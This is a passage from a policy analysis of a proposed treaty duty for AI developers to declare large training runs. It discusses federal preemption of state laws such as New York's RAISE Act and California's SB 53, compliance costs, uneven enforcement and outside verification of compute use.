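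An executive order by President Trump also suggests several ways to challenge the state laws, including the argument that federal law should displace them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That argument would not apply to a treaty, because Congress would implement the treaty through federal law. A treaty would still face political opposition, because a government that dislikes state reporting rules is unlikely to want international ones.

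The cost of a duty to declare depends mainly on its design. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, from 12 developers. Even if the number of developers has since tripled, a threshold duty would apply to a few dozen companies worldwide, most of which already employ people to deal with regulators. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the states' regulatory systems, and a government could fund declarations the same way. A territorial duty would be much more expensive, because officials would have to search thousands of start-ups for the few that do relevant work, and many of those would have no staff to write an entry.

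Enforcement would be uneven whichever design states chose. In the United States, employees can report violations, journalists can sue for records and courts can impose penalties. A developer in a country without these checks could leave out a project with little risk, so honest states would reveal more. Even the American penalties are not very large. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, no more than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer subject to the penalty. In New York and Illinois, the fine for failing to file an ownership statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

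The best duties are ones that outsiders can partly check. A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so other governments can compare a declaration with chip sales, satellite images and power use. They can't check small experiments this way. A treaty could therefore impose a firm duty to declare large runs and, at first, only a best-efforts duty to declare small private experiments, so that no state's security depends on trusting another state's list of small projects.
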